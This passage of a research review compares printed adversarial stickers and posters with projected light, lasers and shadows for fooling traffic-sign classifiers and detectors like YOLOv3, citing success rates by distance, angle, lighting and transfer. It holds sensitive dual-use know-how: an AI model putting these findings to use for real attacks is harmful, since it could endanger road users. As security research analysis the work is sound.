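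Detectors are harder to attack. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019) hid a stop sign from YOLOv3 with stickers that covered 20 to 25% of it. They filmed outdoors in the early afternoon, on a sunny and a cloudy day, from 5 to 25 metres away. The detector missed the sign in 60% of frames from straight ahead and in 83% from an angle of 60 degrees. It missed the sign 70% of the time at 10 to 15 metres and 89% at 20 to 25 metres. In drives at 6 and 30 km/h, the attack succeeded in 60 to 75% of frames. This method and the stop sign stickers were among the printed attacks that mostly failed on production cars.

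Tests from 2025 and 2026, several of them small, suggest that printed patches still fool newer models. MohajerAnsari and colleagues stuck two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of its surface. Their four undefended networks, two ResNets and two transformers, misread the sign in 10 of 16 photographs taken from 0.8 to 4.6 metres. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a success rate close to 80% for printed patches against a classifier known to the attacker. The rate fell with distance, but the signs were A4 printouts, much smaller than real ones.

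In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle approached a printed stop sign with an adversarial pattern from 50 metres away. The pattern fooled the vehicle's detector at 25 and 20 metres. A second network in the vehicle, which outlines each object, still found the sign at both distances because the attacker had optimized the pattern only against the detector.

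### Ink in bright and dim light

A printed patch changes how much light a surface reflects, whereas a projector adds light to the surface. If a camera records white paint at 180 and a black sticker next to it at 8, both values stay the same when the ambient light increases tenfold and the camera cuts its exposure to a tenth. The sticker therefore keeps its contrast in sunshine, while projected patterns fade.

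Ma and colleagues used printed posters to create false signs, and their results show that print depends on lighting differently from attacks that use light. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLOv5 detected the false sign at distances of up to 30 metres.

| Conditions | Ambient light (lux) | False stop sign | False 5 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 18,000 | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy | 7,000 | 74.7% | 98.8% |
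| Night | 80 | 47.8% | 96.6% |

The stop sign poster was least effective in the dark, where projectors work best, while the speed limit poster worked about equally well in all three conditions. Strong sun can weaken printed attacks too. In the road tests for *Seeing isn't Believing*, they worked best in bright light that didn't fall directly on the print, because direct sun caused heavy reflections.

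### Freedom to choose the pattern

The table shows how many numbers the attacker can choose with each method. The sticker figures are rough estimates that assume a stop sign filling the picture, stickers covering a fifth of the sign, and three colour values per pixel.

| Method | Numbers to choose | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Round patch of reflected light | 3 | brighter only |
| Laser beam | 5 | brighter only |
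| Triangular shadow | 6 | darker only |
| Ten laser spots | 50 | brighter only |
| Sticker, picture 32 pixels wide | about 500 | any printable colour |
| Projected grid of 25 by 25 cells | 1,875 | brighter only, depending on the paint |
| Sticker, picture 200 pixels wide | about 20,000 | any printable colour |

On the small sign classifiers, the projector can therefore set more values than the sticker can, but each within a narrower range. In the earlier example, a projector that added at most 60 units of light could raise the blue value of red paint from 10 to 16, while a white sticker would raise it to 180. On white paint, a black sticker can lower the value from 180 to 8, while added light can't lower it.

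Light-based attacks vary in how well they can force a particular wrong label. Zhong and colleagues couldn't choose the label with a shadow, and the mirror attack forced a chosen label only about 21% of the time in software. Huang and Ling's projected patterns did much better, forcing chosen labels on Inception v3 in 42 to 77% of attempts, depending on how visible the pattern was.

Eykholt and colleagues attacked the same kind of network with printed stickers. A sticker on a microwave produced the label "phone" from nine of ten positions, and one on a mug produced "cash machine" from ten of 14. These rates look better than the projector's, even though the camera moved between photographs. But they cover only one label for each of two objects, while Huang and Ling tried ten labels on each of 13 scenes, so the gap could come from the choice of labels.

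More freedom doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer better to other detectors. Ma and colleagues tested the false stop sign from *Seeing isn't Believing* in software on eight detectors. It succeeded in 98.6% of cases on YOLOv3, the detector it was made for, but in 0.5 to 20.4% on the other seven. Their own poster had an average success rate of 82.7% across all eight.

The model used to compute the attack seems to matter as much as the medium. Outdoors, stickers computed on Faster R-CNN hid the stop sign from other detectors in 58 to 78% of frames, while those computed on YOLOv3 mostly did so in less than 20%. Lovisotto and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with projected light. Patterns made for Mask R-CNN, a close relative of Faster R-CNN, fooled YOLOv3 much more often than patterns made for YOLOv3 fooled Mask R-CNN.

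Printed patches also appear to work better than light at an angle. The art stickers fooled LISA-CNN from 60 degrees to the side, whereas the success rate of the laser spots fell from about 81% head-on to 42% at 45 degrees. Hu and colleagues' photographs of coloured lamps fooled ten other classifiers 73 to 100% of the time when taken head-on. At 45 degrees, nine of the ten misclassified fewer than a quarter of the photographs.

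The medium probably doesn't explain this difference. When a camera views a matte surface at an angle, a patch of light narrows just as ink does. But the sticker studies optimized their patterns over many viewing angles, while Hu and colleagues varied only brightness, position and colour. Lovisotto and colleagues included angles of up to 30 degrees, and in dim light their projection worked at nearly all the angles they tested. On a real road sign, the reflective coating could still make projected light less effective than print.

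### Few fair comparisons

A fair comparison would test a printed patch and a light pattern on the same object, against the same model and under the same ambient light. Most studies that might be used to compare the two fall far short of this.

| Study | Compared with | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Laser Spot* | Laser beam | Copied success rates |
| *Adversarial Laser Spot* | Stickers | Pictures only |
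| Hu and colleagues | Laser beam | Copied success rates |
| Hu and colleagues | Stickers and shadows | Pictures only |
| Zhong and colleagues | Stickers | Same datasets and network designs, no rerun |
| *RFLA* | Two patch methods and a drawn curve | Rerun on the same pictures, in software |
| MohajerAnsari and colleagues | Shadows and stickers | Same four networks, but shadows in software and stickers on a real sign |

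Only *RFLA* reran patch attacks on the same pictures as its own light attack. One of the two patch attacks pastes a textured patch at an optimized position, and the other optimizes the patch's shape and pattern. But *RFLA*'s software also simulates reflected light by painting over the picture, so the test compares two kinds of overlay, neither of which behaves like light from a real lamp.

The same study also compared straight lines of simulated light with curved scratches, both added to the pictures by software. The lines succeeded on 77.9% of pictures on average and the curves on 76.0%. The similar results are unsurprising, because both attacks add thin coloured marks to the picture.

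The 2026 test by MohajerAnsari and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison for newer networks, because neither the shadows nor the stickers were made for the networks under test. The four networks misread about 40% of the shaded American signs and 62.5% of the photographs with stickers. But there were only 16 photographs with stickers, so the true rate for stickers could lie anywhere between about 35 and 85%, even if the photographs were independent, and the result doesn't establish that stickers are more effective than shadows.

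Separate studies tested stickers and projected images on stop signs against YOLOv3, which allows a rough comparison. Indoors, with the camera facing the sign, the stickers in *Seeing isn't Believing* hid it from the detector in 92.4% of frames. The projected image hid it in 100% of frames at 120 lux but only 17.8% at 600 lux. Outdoors in the early afternoon, when the light would normally be well above 600 lux, the stickers worked in 60% of frames from straight ahead. The cameras, distances and settings differed, but the gap in bright light is large and consistent with ambient light washing out a projection. Light attacks seem to be about as effective as printed ones in a dim room and much less effective by day, though reflected sunlight and shadows may be exceptions.

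LISA-CNN is less useful for ranking light against printed patches, because almost any optimized change can fool it. The shadow fooled it in every frame outdoors, the projection in every frame near sunset, and the stickers in most frames from a moving car. The sticker study also set a harder task, since it counted an attack as successful only when the network gave one chosen label.

### Contact, equipment and traces

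An attacker has to reach a sign to put a sticker on it. Afterwards the sticker needs no power, equipment or attention, and it acts on every passing car until someone removes it, but it also remains as evidence. But printed attacks don't always require contact with the sign. Ma and colleagues propose placing their posters on billboards, the backs of vehicles or clothing, which works for creating a false sign but not for hiding a real one.

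A lamp or projector leaves nothing on the sign, but the equipment has to stay within sight of it throughout the attack. The laser spots needed ten pointers, each on its own tripod, and the projector in the stop sign tests stood about 2 metres away. Hu and colleagues put the cost of their lamps below 50 dollars, so price isn't necessarily an obstacle. An ordinary desktop printer, however, was enough to make the hiding stickers.

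Shadow attacks share some features with projected light and some with printed patches. The attacker doesn't have to touch the sign, but the cardboard that casts the shadow has to hang close to it and works only while the sun is in the right place. If the attacker leaves the cardboard there, passers-by can find it much as they could find a sticker.

The main advantage of light is that the attacker can switch it off, as Hu and colleagues and *Adversarial Laser Spot* both stress. This advantage is smaller against a car that remembers signs, because the light has to stay on for most of the approach. A projector can also show a new pattern within seconds if the target or the ambient light changes, whereas a sticker has to be printed again. A projection that covers the whole sign can evade defences, such as SentiNet, that look for a small suspicious region.

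### What people notice

Researchers who claim that light is less conspicuous than print often rely on their own pictures. Both *Adversarial Laser Spot* and the study by Hu and colleagues show their photographs beside earlier ones of signs with stickers and conclude that the light is harder to notice. Hu and colleagues also say that people would have difficulty telling their lamps from ordinary neon light, but they don't report testing this with people.

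Results from user studies are more mixed. Ma and colleagues showed 121 people pictures of printed attacks that imitate signs. Only 12% thought the poster from *Seeing isn't Believing* was likely to appear in daily life, compared with 41% for the new poster, which contains elements such as pandas. The figure was 63% for another kind of poster, with the word "STOP" on it, but 68% of the participants also mistook it for a real stop sign.

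In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, 32 people rated pictures with laser beams as much less realistic than ordinary pictures of signs. But about four in five people who watched simulated drives overlooked the strips of sunlight that misled lane detectors. So how noticeable an attack is depends heavily on the pattern, whether it is made with light or print.

These studies used different questions and scenes, so their percentages can't show whether people notice stickers more readily than light. A direct test would show the same people the same sign, once with stickers and once with light, preferably on a real street. It would have to include the surroundings, because a photograph cropped to the sign leaves out the projector, the cardboard or the ten tripods used in the attack.
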